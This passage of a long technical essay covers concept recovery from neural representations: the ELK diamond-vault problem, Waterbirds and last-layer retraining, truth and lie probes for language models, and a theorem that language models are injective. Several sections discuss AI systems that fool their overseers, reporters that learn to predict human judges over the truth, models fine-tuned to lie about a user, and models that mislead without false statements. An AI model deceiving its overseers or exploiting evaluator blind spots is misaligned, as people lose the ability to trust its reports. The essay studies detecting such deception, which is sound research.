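Mathematicians call this condition absolute continuity of Q with respect to P. The diamond example violates it because the tampered state has probability 0 under P and 0.2 under Q.

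No weaker condition would protect every concept. If some event A has P(A) = 0 but Q(A) > 0, let C be the answer to "is the state in A?" and let F be constant. Always answering "no" recovers C almost surely under P, but is wrong with probability Q(A) under Q. For a particular concept, though, the condition can be stronger than necessary. If a cat wanders into the vault, a state that had probability zero in training, the readout is still right as long as the diamond is present and the camera shows it.

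Recovery is rarely perfect, so we also need an approximate form. Suppose the readout g is wrong with probability ε under P, and no event is more than M times as likely under Q as under P. Then g is wrong with probability at most Mε under Q, because the event E that g is wrong satisfies Q(E) ≤ M P(E) = Mε.

A readout that is wrong once in a thousand cases has ε = 0.001. If M = 300, the limit on its error rate under Q is 300 × 0.001 = 0.3, or 30%. The readout reaches this limit if all its errors occur in one state that has probability 0.001 under P and 0.3 under Q. The other states are then less likely under Q than under P, so 300 is the largest ratio. At M = 1,000, the limit is 100%, so it no longer rules out any error rate.

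The approximate form also shows that it matters little whether the probability of tampering in training is zero or just very small. If tampering has probability one in a million under P and 0.2 under Q, then M is 200,000 and the limit on the error rate is again 20%.

A finite test also cannot show that ε is zero. If the owner tries the readout on 1,000 random cases from P and finds no errors, the true error rate could still be 0.3%, since a readout with that error rate makes no errors in 1,000 cases about 5% of the time. With M = 300, an error rate of 0.3% under P allows an error rate as high as 90% under Q. To show with the same confidence that the error rate under Q is at most 1%, the owner would need about 90,000 cases without an error.

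### What small conditional entropy guarantees

Suppose C has k values and someone's guess from F is wrong with probability ε. Fano's inequality states that

H(C | F) ≤ h(ε) + ε log₂(k − 1), where h(ε) = −ε log₂ ε − (1 − ε) log₂(1 − ε).

The two terms correspond to two steps in correcting the guess. Finding out whether the guess is wrong takes at most h(ε) bits on average. If it is wrong, which happens with probability ε, finding out which of the other k − 1 values is right takes at most log₂(k − 1) more bits.

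For a yes-or-no concept the second term is zero, so an error rate of 0.001 means that H(C | F) is at most 0.0114 bits. The inequality also implies that if H(C | F) is 0.0114 bits, every readout has an error rate of at least 0.001.

Small conditional entropy also guarantees that a good readout exists, because the best guess is wrong with probability at most H(C | F)/2. To prove this for a yes-or-no concept, consider a reading at which the best guess is wrong with probability e, which cannot exceed 1/2. The concept's remaining entropy at that reading is h(e). Since h is concave and h(e) equals 2e at e = 0 and e = 1/2, h(e) ≥ 2e in between. Averaging over the readings gives the bound. The same bound holds for concepts with more than two values.

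A conditional entropy of 0.0114 bits thus puts the error rate of the best guess between 0.1% and 0.57%. The rate is lowest if every reading leaves the same 0.1% doubt, and highest if nearly all readings settle the question and the other 1.14% leave both answers equally likely. The second case may be easier to handle, because the owner could send a guard to look whenever one of the uncertain readings came up.

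Li, Yu and Zhong (2026), in *The equivalence of precompactness, zero maximal pattern entropy and bounded mean complexity*, prove that if C has at most r blocks and H(C | F) is small enough, then some coarsening of F with at most r + 1 blocks nearly matches C. They measure the mismatch by pairing the blocks of the two partitions and adding up, over all pairs, the probability that a state lies in exactly one block of the pair. The best guess g(F) is such a coarsening and needs only r blocks. Its mismatch is twice the probability of a wrong guess, and so is at most H(C | F) in bits. Small conditional entropy therefore guarantees a concept that is exactly recoverable from F and almost always agrees with C. One rare error can destroy the meet of two gauges, but approximate recovery gets worse only gradually as errors become more common.

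But H(C | F) can also be small because C hardly varies. Suppose the camera always shows the diamond, and tampering has probability 0.001. The picture then carries no information about the diamond, yet H(C | F) is only 0.0114 bits, because H(C) is itself only 0.0114 bits. Comparing the two shows that the picture doesn't reduce the uncertainty. If tampering becomes 300 times more likely, H(C | F) rises to 0.88 bits, although the picture is the same.

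### A missing distinction and an unused one

If the owner has only the camera's picture, no readout can distinguish the safe state from the tampered one, because the picture is the same in both. The owner needs a finer description, such as one that includes a second camera or a scale under the diamond. Christiano and colleagues recommend using many independent sensors but do not want to rely on them, because a sufficiently capable system might find a plan that fools them all. The owner would also have to keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from the owner's own AI system.

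They look instead at a description that may already contain the distinction. The vault's AI system includes a predictor, a network that takes the video so far and a proposed series of actions and outputs the video that would follow. When the actions involve complicated tampering, the predictor outputs a picture of a diamond. They argue that it must have represented the tampering somewhere in its computation to get this right. This is plausible but not certain, because a predictor only has to separate states that lead to different videos.

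Suppose it is true, and let F′ be the predictor's internal state. Then F′ has different values in the safe and tampered states, so C can be recovered from it. To find the readout, the owner trains a second network, called a reporter, to answer questions from F′, using questions about situations simple enough for people to be sure of the answers.

Two readouts fit these answers. The direct translator converts the predictor's representation into human terms. For example, if the predictor records what is at each point in space, the direct translator can locate the diamond and check whether it is inside the vault. The human simulator takes only the video and the actions from F′ and predicts what a person who saw them would believe. In the next table, a, b and c stand for three values of F′.

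| State | P | F′ | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 0.9 | a | present | present |
| Tampered | 0 | b | absent | present |
| Open theft | 0.1 | c | absent | absent |

By the recoverability theorem, the readout is unique at every reading that occurs in Ω. Training data from P determine it only at readings with positive probability under P, here a and c. At b the reporter could output either answer, just as g could at the digits the die-reading machine never displayed.

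### Why more data of the same kind cannot help

Let g and h be two readouts that agree with probability 1 under P. They differ on each training example with probability zero. A countable union of events of probability zero has probability zero, so with probability 1 they agree on every example, even in an infinite sample. Any loss function that depends only on their outputs therefore gives them the same loss. Someone who thought g three times as likely as h before seeing the data should still think so after a billion examples.

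This argument assumes the labels are correct. If people sometimes mislabel the training data, adding more of it can make the result worse. Suppose the tampered state has probability 0.001 under P and people label it "present". The direct translator then disagrees with the labels once in a thousand cases and the human simulator never does, so with enough data, training will favour the human simulator.

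Friedl and colleagues prove versions of both results for agents that answer questions about their environment. They call an agent honest if it gives the answer it considers most likely, and an evaluation simulator if it gives the answer its evaluator considers most likely. If the evaluator makes mistakes in training that the agent can learn to predict, every agent that answers optimally is an evaluation simulator. If the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some under another distribution, training may still produce an evaluation simulator. In one of their examples, an agent labels computer code as correct or incorrect. Even if an engineer's labels are all right in training, the agent could have learned to predict the engineer's opinion, which will be wrong about code with faults too subtle for the engineer to notice.

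The second theorem assumes a training method that is indifferent between all agents whose answers are optimal in training, and its proof uses the fact that an evaluation simulator is one of them. It does not show that training will produce an evaluation simulator. Real training methods favour some functions over others, so the result depends on which functions they favour. The paper also assumes that people and the agent divide the world into the same variables.

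The forum post *[ASoT] Some thoughts on human abstractions* gives a reason to expect that a language model will more readily learn how people judge things than what is true. To predict what people write about trees, the model needs to capture how people decide that something is a tree, including how a convincing fake can fool them. Their fallible procedure is more useful for this prediction than knowing which objects really are trees.

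### Changing the training data

A single correct label from the tampered state would rule out the human simulator in the table. The forum post relays an argument by Collin Burns that a fairly short list of answers to questions beyond human knowledge would be enough to distinguish the truth from what people think is true. Those answers are hard to get because people do not know them.

Christiano and colleagues consider having one person operate the vault, try to fool another person who is watching, and then label the result. The operator knows which trick they used, so some tampered states now have correct labels. But a different bad readout would also fit these labels. Suppose people could think of a hundred weaknesses in the camera's software. A readout that checked for all hundred would match the operator's labels, but it would miss an attack exploiting a fact about transistors that no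 human knows.

Giving the operator AI assistants moves more states into the training data, but the same problem can recur if there are still states in which the best available human judgement is wrong, since nobody can label those correctly. Christiano and colleagues argue that closing this gap could take far more computing power than training the predictor did, because a network can learn to predict something with less computation than it takes for people to understand it.

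The Alignment Research Center, the organisation behind the diamond example, held a contest for solutions in early 2022. It received 197 proposals and paid out $274,000, but none solved the problem in general. *ELK prize results* lists the main ideas with a counterexample to each. One idea was to train the reporter in simulations, where the programmer knows where the diamond is. Tampered states can then be labelled correctly, but only in the simulation, and a reporter that translates directly there might not do so in the real world.

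Another approach was to train on a series of increasingly careful evaluators and hope that the reporter extrapolates to the truth. The reporter might instead imitate an evaluator slightly better than the last one in the series, who could still miss some tampering. Labelling each example with the quality of its evaluator avoids this, but then nothing determines how the reporter responds to a quality level absent from training.

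*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) applies a similar idea to language models. During training, the model is told how good the oversight is, over a range of levels. In use, it is asked for the answers that an ideal evaluator would approve. This may work if models continue the trend across levels. But the reading "ideal evaluator" has probability zero in training, so the transfer rule gives no guarantee.

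### Preferring one readout to another

If the human simulator and the direct translator fit the training data equally well, a training method can break the tie by penalising some feature of the simulator. The simulator has to contain a whole model of human reasoning, whereas the translator has to encode only how the predictor represents a few concepts, so a penalty on complexity might favour the translator. Christiano and colleagues reply that the simulator could instead be the simpler of the two. If the predictor works with atoms or fields, the function that computes how many people are in a room may be more complicated than a model of a person looking at the room.

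Another proposal is to penalize a readout for using the late stages of the predictor's computation. The direct translator can produce its answer once the predictor has computed where the diamond is, but the human simulator seems to need the finished video. This penalty can fail if a thief first tampers with the camera so that it will always show the diamond, and only later decides whether to take it. The owner's belief is then settled before the diamond's location is, and a readout that produces its answer as early as possible would output "present" before the thief has decided.

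One proposal in the contest was to penalise abrupt changes in the reporter's answers. Suppose thieves put a screen with a false picture in front of the camera, faster each time, until the move fits between two frames of video. The direct translator gives nearly the same answers throughout, while the human simulator suddenly switches from "absent" to "present". But the penalty has to measure change in the predictor's internal state, and a small change there can represent a large change in the world. If the predictor stored its conclusions as sentences, adding the word "not" would be such a change.

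All these objections describe possible worlds in which a method would fail. Christiano and colleagues reject a method as soon as they find such a world, because they want a method that works however capable AI systems become. The objections do not show that the methods fail on existing networks. To find that out, researchers have to test readouts on changed data.

### Detecting unfamiliar reasons

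A system could raise an alarm at readings that never occurred in training instead of choosing an answer. In training, the predictor outputs a picture of a diamond because light reflects off a stable arrangement of atoms. Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* proposes finding this explanation in the predictor's computation and checking whether it applies to each new case. If a thief replaces the diamond with a perfect fake between two frames, the picture is the same but the explanation no longer holds.

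When the proposal appeared in 2022, the center had no adequate definition of an explanation and thought that finding explanations in a large network might be impossible. A harmless novelty can also change the explanation, such as a guard taking the diamond out for cleaning and putting it back. The alarm would show that something is unfamiliar, but not that the diamond is missing.

*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (2023) suggests that tampering may be easier to detect than other hidden facts because failed attempts can leave evidence, but calls this quite speculative. Johnston et al. (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, tried many kinds of detector on language models that behave differently in certain contexts. Some detectors separated unfamiliar cases from familiar ones well on some tasks, but none worked across all the models and tasks.

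## Bird photographs and truth probes: testing recovery outside the training data

To check whether a readout still works when the data change, researchers build a training set in which an easy cue nearly always agrees with the concept, then test the readout on data in which the two often disagree. The best-known example uses photographs of birds.

### Waterbirds

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto pictures of water or land. The concept C is whether the bird is a waterbird, such as a gull or a mallard, or a landbird. In the training images, 95% of waterbirds appear on water and 95% of landbirds on land. In the test images, each type of bird appears equally often on water and on land. Type and background divide the images into four groups, and the researchers report average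 accuracy as well as accuracy on the group where the model does worst.

A readout that used only the background would classify 95% of the training images correctly but get every image in the two rare groups wrong. In the diamond example, the revealing state had probability zero in training. Here the training data includes the exceptions, but the smallest group, waterbirds on land, has only 56 of the 4,795 images.

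Sagawa and colleagues trained a standard image network until it classified every training image correctly, including the exceptions. Its average accuracy on new images was 97.3%, with each group weighted by its share of the training data, but its accuracy on the worst group was 60.0%. This barely lowers the average because waterbirds on land have a weight of only 1.2%. A network could get all of them wrong and still average almost 99%.

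The network had apparently memorised many of the exceptions without learning to classify new images like them. When the researchers added a penalty that kept it from fitting every image, accuracy on the worst group fell to 35.7% on the training images and 21.3% on new ones. Average accuracy on new images was still 95.7%.

To fix this, they minimised the loss on the worst group instead of the average loss. With careful tuning, this gave a worst-group accuracy of 91.4%, compared with 63.7% for ordinary training tuned in a similar way. But the method requires a group label for every training image.

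### Retraining the last layer

The last layer of such a network computes weighted sums of the activations it receives, so if F is those activations, the last layer is a readout of F. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) replaced only this layer of an ordinarily trained network, fitting the new one to a small set of images with equal numbers from all four groups. Worst-group accuracy rose from 74.9% to 92.9%. Average accuracy fell from 98.1% to 94.2%, because the background is a useful clue when it matches the bird 95% of the time.

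F was the same before and after, so the activations had already separated the two types of bird well enough for 92.9%. The original readout had put too much weight on the background.

Kirichenko and colleagues also tested networks, without retraining, on birds against plain grey. A network trained on the usual images scored 93.7% on its worst group, close to the 94.7% of a network trained on balanced images. A network trained on images with no exceptions scored 94% on grey but 38.4% with the backgrounds restored.

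All these networks had first learned from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, so they may have been able to tell birds apart before they saw Waterbirds. A further experiment skipped this pretraining and used images with a handwritten 0 or 1 in the top half and a harder picture, such as a coat or a dress, in the bottom half. When the digit always matched the label in training, the network got every image in the worst group wrong at test time. A new linear readout of its activations still recovered the clothing with high accuracy. The readout was much less accurate when the harder pictures were photographs of cars and trucks, so retraining the last layer does not always work.

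Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, varied the balance of the original training images and the retraining images separately. Retraining clearly beat ordinary training only when the retraining images were better balanced than the originals. The gain therefore comes mainly from giving more weight to images in which bird and background disagree. This contrasts with earlier reports that retraining helps even when the new images are as unbalanced as the old ones, which would mean that something other than balance is responsible.

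*Superclass-Guided Representation Disentanglement for Spurious Correlation Mitigation* (2025) addresses the hardest case, in which the training images have no exceptions and so fit a background readout and a bird readout equally well. Its method uses a superclass, a broader category such as "bird", as guidance and reaches 83.0% on the worst group, or 85.6% with 5% exceptions. *HSFM* (2026) builds on the idea that the fault often lies in the decision rule rather than the features. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) still uses Waterbirds as one of its four benchmarks.

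### Upper limits only

The overall error rate is a weighted average of the error rates in the four groups, so it can't exceed the highest of them, whatever the groups' proportions. Apart from sampling error, a worst-group accuracy of 92.9% therefore limits the overall error rate to at most 7.1%. By Fano's inequality, H(C | F) is then at most h(0.071), or about 0.37 bits.

The original last layer had a worst-group error rate of 25.1%, which gives an upper limit of 0.81 bits on H(C | F). Both limits apply to the same H(C | F) because the activations are the same. A readout's error rate can show that H(C | F) is small but not that it is large, because a better readout may exist.

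The limit applies only to the kinds of image in the test. All the land backgrounds are forests, so the 92.9% does not measure performance on gulls in a car park. Hill and colleagues also note that some of the labels are wrong, so part of the 7.1% may be correct answers marked as errors.

### True statements and the word "not"

Probes for whether a statement is true raise the same questions.

In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) trained linear probes, which use a weighted sum of activations, on simple statements about one topic and tested them on statements about other topics. In the 13-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions of Meta's LLaMA-2, probes trained on comparisons of numbers were right about more than 95% of statements about the meanings of Spanish words. Probes on the 7-billion version transferred less well.

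A probe that seems to track truth might track only how probable a text is. To check this, Marks and Tegmark trained other probes to tell likely text from unlikely text. These probes did worse than chance on some datasets where true statements tend to be less probable than false ones, such as datasets of negated statements. For example, after "The city of Paris is not in", the model gives "France" the highest probability of any country, though it makes the statement false.

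*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) shows one way that learning to predict text can lead a very small model to separate true statements from false ones. If true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near other false ones, then separating them helps the model predict what comes next. The model first memorised individual facts and only much later learned to separate true from false linearly.

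Early probes failed on negated statements. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, rebuilt probes by Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell for an earlier LLaMA model with 33 billion parameters. After training on other topics, the probes correctly classified 81–83% of scientific statements as true or false. On negated versions, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", their accuracy was 37–41%, worse than guessing.

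Four statements show how a probe can do worse than chance.

| Statement | True? | Do the city and country go together? | Contains "not"? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | yes | yes | no |
| Paris is in Egypt | no | no | no |
| Paris is not in France | no | yes | yes |
| Paris is not in Egypt | yes | no | yes |

For affirmative statements, truth and "the city and country go together" are the same concept, so affirmative data can't determine which one a probe tracks. For negated statements they are opposites, so a probe that tracked only the pairing would be right about every affirmative statement and wrong about every negated one.

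Truth is the XOR of the other two columns, as in the example of the two coins, and a linear probe can't compute an XOR. Suppose the probe adds a to the score when the city and country go together and b when "not" appears, and outputs "true" above some threshold t. From top to bottom, the four scores are a, 0, a + b and b. For the probe to be right on all four, the true statements' scores, a and b, must both be above t, so a + b > 2t. The false statements' scores, 0 and a + b, must both be at most t, so a + b ≤ 2t, which is a contradiction. If a linear probe succeeds on all four, the activations must contain more than these two features added together.

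### Finding the cause of a failure

Levinstein and Herrmann's probes were four-layer neural networks, which can compute an XOR, but their training data contained few negations. The researchers then added the affirmative versions of the test statements and 550 negated statements about companies to the training data, but accuracy on the negated facts rose only to 53–60%. They concluded that the original probes were probably tracking some other feature that correlates with truth in their training data.

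This leaves three possible causes. The training data may still have allowed a wrong readout, the probe may have been unable to express or find the right one, or the activations may not have contained the distinction. Researchers can tell these apart by changing one thing at a time.

One control, which Marks and Tegmark include, is to train the same type of probe on some of the new statements and test it on the rest. If the new probe succeeds, the activations and the type of probe are both good enough, and the original probe failed because of its training data. If the new probe fails, a more flexible one might succeed, although a flexible enough probe can succeed on almost any network. If every probe fails, the activations probably don't determine which statements are true, but proving this would require two statements with identical activations and different truth values.

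Another control changes the network while keeping the probes and the data the same. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) tested on six topics whether probes carry over to negated statements. The probes failed on all six in Llama-2-7B, worked on four in Llama-2-13B, and worked on all six in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. The type of probe hardly mattered in the more capable models. The activations of weaker models may therefore have partly caused the failures of 2023.

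### Lies that a prompt calls for

Recent studies mostly report a probe's AUROC, the probability that the probe scores a randomly chosen true statement higher than a randomly chosen false one. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance, and 0 means the probe ranks every false statement above every true one.

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, 2026) trained probes on Llama 3.3 70B using definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics. A probe trained on any one of these worked well on the other four. But the probes did barely better than chance on two kinds of lie, with an AUROC of about 0.55. In one, the model changes its answer to a science question to agree with a user who claims to be an expert. In the other, a prompt tells the model to pretend to be dishonest, so true statements go against the instruction.

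A single linear probe trained on all the domains together scored well on every one. The activations therefore contained the distinction in a form that a linear probe could use, and the failures came from the narrow training data. But this probe was trained on examples of every kind of lie in the test, so its success doesn't show how it would do on a new kind.

Ying and colleagues also compared original models with versions trained further as chat assistants. Probes trained on factual kinds of truth had an AUROC of 0.74 on the flattering answers in the original 70-billion-parameter model and 0.62 in the chat version. For an 8-billion-parameter model, the figures were 0.74 and 0.59. The assistant training had changed the activations so that flattering lies looked less like other falsehoods.

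von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, looked for the cues that probes use in place of truth. They had models answer questions as an ordinary assistant and as characters with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther. In one version of the test, each answer follows the prompt that produced it, so a probe can get everything right by recognising the character in the prompt. In the other version, true and false answers both follow the character's prompt.

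Two further tests reverse the usual link between truth and another concept. In the likelihood test, earlier examples in the prompt make the false answer more probable. In the compliance test, only the false answer follows the instructions. For example, the prompt asks for 7 + 6 in square brackets, and the choice is between "(13)" and "[11]". The table gives the AUROC of some of the probes on Llama 3.3 70B.

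| Training data | Separate prompts | Shared prompt | Likelihood | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple facts and negations | 0.899 | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.105 |
| True facts after instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.399 | 0.170 |
| Replies to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.141 |
| Truthful and dishonest replies to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.639 | 0.032 |
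| Simple facts, negations and forced wrong answers | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

All five probes appear to work well on separate prompts. On the shared prompt, two of them score below chance, and on the compliance test, four score close to 0, which suggests that they had largely learned to detect whether an answer follows instructions.

The last row is von Klinski and colleagues' own probe. They trained it on the simple facts and negations, plus questions with an instruction to answer incorrectly, and labelled the answers by whether they were true. In the added examples, the true answer is improbable and violates the instruction, so perfect scores on likelihood and compliance are unsurprising, as the researchers say. The result with the shared prompt is better evidence, because the training data contained no characters with false beliefs. As with Waterbirds, adding cases in which the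 cue and the concept disagree greatly improved the readout without changing the network.

The probe scored at least 0.900 with both kinds of prompt on all three models in the study. But there are probably other misleading cues. On one of the models, Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe scored almost perfectly on all of the researchers' tests for particular cues, but only 0.171 with the shared prompt.

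### Lies learned in training

A model can also learn to lie through fine-tuning, which is further training on chosen examples. For *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) made 13 such models at the UK's AI Security Institute. One acts on the belief that the user is a woman, for instance by choosing feminine forms in a French translation, but when asked, it denies having any information about the user's gender.

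The researchers tested two probes and a classifier based on the probabilities of the model's yes-or-no answers to unrelated questions. Across 31 models with 2 billion to a trillion parameters, all three tended to detect prompted lies better in more capable models. For the models the researchers later fine-tuned, the median balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy on lies and on honest answers, was 0.81–0.85 on prompted lies and 0.50–0.65 on fine-tuned lies. A separate AI model that read the written reasoning scored 0.82, but it had an advantage because the researchers had kept only cases in which the reasoning revealed the belief.

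Cooney and colleagues trained new detectors for each fine-tuned model, so the drop did not come from using a probe on a different model from the one it was trained on. They also prompted the original models to keep the same secret about the user's gender. The "Did you lie?" probe still had a balanced accuracy of 0.85 on these models, so fine-tuning probably caused its drop. The other two detectors were near chance here too, which suggests that they fail on this kind of lie whether the model is prompted or fine-tuned to tell it.

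Part of the trouble was the threshold for calling a reply a lie. One probe had an AUROC of 0.75 on the fine-tuned lies but a balanced accuracy of only 0.52. Its scores still helped separate lies from honest replies, but the researchers had set the threshold on ordinary replies, and it was in the wrong place. A threshold problem also affected an earlier study, which had reported that a probe caught at least 96% of lies while flagging 1% of honest answers. Cooney and colleagues found a discrepancy in the code that set the threshold, and after correcting it they got 73.2%.

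A high AUROC on each of several datasets does not guarantee that one readout works for all of them. Suppose a probe scores false statements 1 and true ones 2 in one dataset, and false statements 2 and true ones 3 in another. Its AUROC is 1 on both, but a score of 2 means "true" in the first and "false" in the second, so truth is not a function of the score on the combined data.

Sometimes a probe seems to make mistakes because the labels are wrong. Cooney and colleagues count a statement as a lie only if the model believes it is false. If fine-tuning changes the model's belief along with its answer, a probe that detects no lie is right and the label is wrong. They examined seven families of existing test models and found limited evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposed to be hiding. Von Klinski and colleagues use a different concept of lying, under which a role-playing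 model lies whenever it contradicts what it would say as an ordinary assistant, whatever the character believes.

Even a perfect truth probe would miss some deception. Berger (2026), in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, found that some models can reliably mislead without saying anything false. Since a true statement can be misleading and a sincere one can be mistaken, neither truth nor honesty refines the other.

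## A language model that keeps every prompt distinct

To prove that a network's activations lack a concept, we need two inputs with identical activations but different values of the concept. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that in almost every standard language model, no two prompts have identical activations.

The theorem is about decoder-only transformers, the design behind GPT-2, Llama and most chatbots. Such a model takes a prompt as a sequence of tokens. In each layer, it computes a list of numbers, called a state, for each token, using only that token and the ones before it. Only the last token's state can depend on the whole prompt, and the model predicts the next token from that state.

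### The theorem

Let θ be the list of the model's parameters, and let r(s; θ) be the final-layer state of the last token in the prompt s. The theorem makes four assumptions.

1. The vocabulary is finite, and prompts have at most K tokens.
2. Parameters and activations are real numbers, and every component of the network is real-analytic, which means that near each point it equals a convergent power series.
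3. The initial parameters come from a distribution with a density, such as a normal distribution.
4. Training consists of a finite number of gradient descent steps, with step sizes between 0 and 1.

Then, with probability 1, r(s; θ) ≠ r(s′; θ) for every two different prompts s and s′ after training.

The probability is over the random initial parameters, not the prompts. Almost every network separates all the prompts, whereas almost-sure refinement allowed exceptions in a set of states with probability zero.

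### Why collisions have measure zero

A single neuron shows why the second assumption matters. Suppose it has one parameter θ and outputs tanh(θx), which is real-analytic. The inputs x = 1 and x = 2 then give the same output only if θ = 0. If the neuron instead outputs max(0, θx), which is not real-analytic, both inputs give 0 for every θ ≤ 0, which is half of all parameter values.

For two different prompts, let h(θ) be the squared distance between their last-token states when the network has parameters θ. The network is built from real-analytic functions using sums, products, quotients with nonzero denominators and compositions, which all give real-analytic functions, so h is real-analytic too. A real-analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of measure zero, meaning a set with no volume. So if h(θ) > 0 for at least one parameter setting, the two prompts have the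 same last-token state only on a set of parameters with measure zero.

Nikolaou and colleagues construct such a setting. If the prompts differ in length or in their last token, they switch off the rest of the network, so that the last state depends only on the last token and its position. They then assign different values to different tokens and positions. If the prompts have the same length and the same last token, they find the first position where the prompts differ and set one attention head, a component that copies information between positions, to bring the token at that position into the last state.

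There are finitely many pairs of prompts, so the parameter values at which at least one pair collides also form a set of measure zero. Random initial parameters are in this set with probability zero.

Training could still move the parameters into that set. For the neuron with tanh, suppose the loss is θ²/2. A gradient descent step of size η changes θ to (1 − η)θ, so a step of size 1 sends every θ to 0, where different inputs give the same output. A step of size 1/2 halves θ, so θ never reaches 0 unless it starts there.

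The general proof rules out the first kind of step. The determinant of the step's derivative matrix is a real-analytic function of θ, and Nikolaou and colleagues show that it is not zero everywhere, so it is zero only on a set of measure zero. Everywhere else the step is locally invertible and cannot squash a region with volume into a set without any. The parameters therefore still have a density after each step, and their probability of landing in the collision set remains zero. The same argument works when each step uses only a batch of the training data. ∎

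People can still build a network with collisions by hand, for example by giving two tokens the same embedding (the list of numbers that represents a token at the input).

### Searching for collisions

After 100 halvings, the toy parameter is still not zero, but the two outputs are too close for any instrument to tell apart. Nikolaou and colleagues therefore measured distances in six models, including Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and members of the GPT-2 and Gemma 3 families. They compared the last-token states of 100,000 prompts from web pages, Wikipedia, computer code and other text. They counted any distance below 10⁻⁶ as a collision and found none among about 5 billion pairs. In Llama-3.1-8B, the smallest distance was 0.001 in the first layer and 0.62 in the last.

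They then took the ten prompts whose states were closest together and extended each with every token in the vocabulary, one at a time. For Gemma 3 1B this gave more than 343 billion pairs, and again none collided. Even so, these searches cover a tiny fraction of possible prompts.

von Strauss (2025), in *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*, relates distances to the amount of disturbance a model can tolerate. Let m be the smallest distance between the states of any two prompts in a finite set. If each state moves by less than m/2, no two can meet. A larger disturbance can merge the closest pair by moving both states to the point halfway between them.

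Rounding is one such disturbance. If we round each of a state's d numbers to the nearest multiple of δ, each number moves by at most δ/2 and the state by at most √d δ/2. All the prompts therefore stay distinct if δ < m/√d. For Llama-3.1-8B, d is 4,096, so any δ below m/64 is small enough, and a larger δ may also keep the prompts distinct.

When von Strauss rounded the activations of the chat version of this model to 8 bits, no prompts in the sample collided. At 4 bits, 1,713 pairs collided, mostly in the deeper layers. Nikolaou and colleagues found no collisions at 4 bits, but they rounded the model's weights rather than its activations.

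Even at ordinary precision, some different prompts must produce the same state. With 16 bits per number, a state in Llama-3.1-8B has at most 2^65,536 possible values. The vocabulary has about 128,000 tokens, so there are more than 2^67,000 prompts of 4,000 tokens, a length the model accepts. This does not contradict the theorem, which assumes real numbers. Most of these prompts are meaningless strings, so ordinary texts may still produce the same state extremely rarely or never.

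### Getting the prompt back

Nikolaou and colleagues also give an algorithm, SIPIT, that reconstructs a prompt from the states at all its positions in one layer. The first state depends only on the first token, so the algorithm tries tokens until one reproduces that state. It keeps that token and repeats the search at each later position. For a prompt of 20 tokens and GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257, this takes at most about a million trials, whereas there are about 10⁹⁴ prompts of that length.

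SIPIT recovered 100 out of 100 such prompts from GPT-2 Small, taking 28 seconds each on average. It uses gradients to decide which tokens to try first. Trying tokens in random order took over an hour per prompt on average.

*Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (Słowikowski and Majewski, 2026) describes a slower method that searches among continuous values and chooses a token only at the end. The method recovered 66.9% of ten-token web texts exactly, and 97.5% with a longer search and more candidate tokens. Common function words caused most of the errors.

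The theorem implies that the last token's state alone determines the prompt, but Nikolaou and colleagues leave an efficient method for recovering the prompt from that state alone to future work. SIPIT needs the earlier states to check one token at a time.

Nikolaou and colleagues point out that companies that store activations are in effect storing their users' text. Adding noise can prevent recovery, but it also makes the activations less useful. In *Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle*, Bell (2026) tried 1,536 settings of Gaussian noise on single states, and none gave both moderate privacy and moderately useful activations.

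### Every concept on prompts is recoverable

Let Ω be the set of prompts with at most K tokens, and let F map each prompt to the model's last-token state. By the theorem, each block of F's partition contains exactly one prompt, so the partition refines every other partition of Ω. Every concept on prompts can therefore be recovered from F, and by the Doob–Dynkin lemma the readout g can be chosen to be measurable.

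These concepts include whether a prompt is in French, whether it has a prime number of letters, and whether a computer program written in it would ever stop. No algorithm can decide the last of these for all programs, but for a finite set of prompts there is a table of correct answers, and g can be that table.

The refinement test therefore doesn't rule out any concept defined on prompts. It also can't show that a network learned anything, because the theorem holds before training, when the parameters are random. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) sketches an extension of the theorem from states to the model's next-token probabilities. If the extension is right, those probabilities alone determine the prompt.

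Truth is also a concept on prompts, if we hold the rest of the world fixed. A table could record which prompts are true statements, including statements about things nobody has discovered. g would then contain the answers, and the network would only distinguish the prompts from one another.

The theorem does not cover facts that the prompt leaves open. Suppose a prompt reads "I have just tossed a coin. Did it land heads?" The activations are the same whichever way the coin landed, so they do not determine the answer.

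Some concepts also cannot be recovered from a state in the middle of a prompt, because that state does not depend on later words. "The old man slept" and "The old man the boats" have the same state at "man", but the word is a noun in the first and a verb in the second, so its part of speech cannot be recovered from that state.

Researchers sometimes steer a model by adding a vector to its activations. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (2026) argues that almost surely no prompt produces the resulting states, so a concept's values on prompts do not determine what g should output on those states.

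### The data-processing argument

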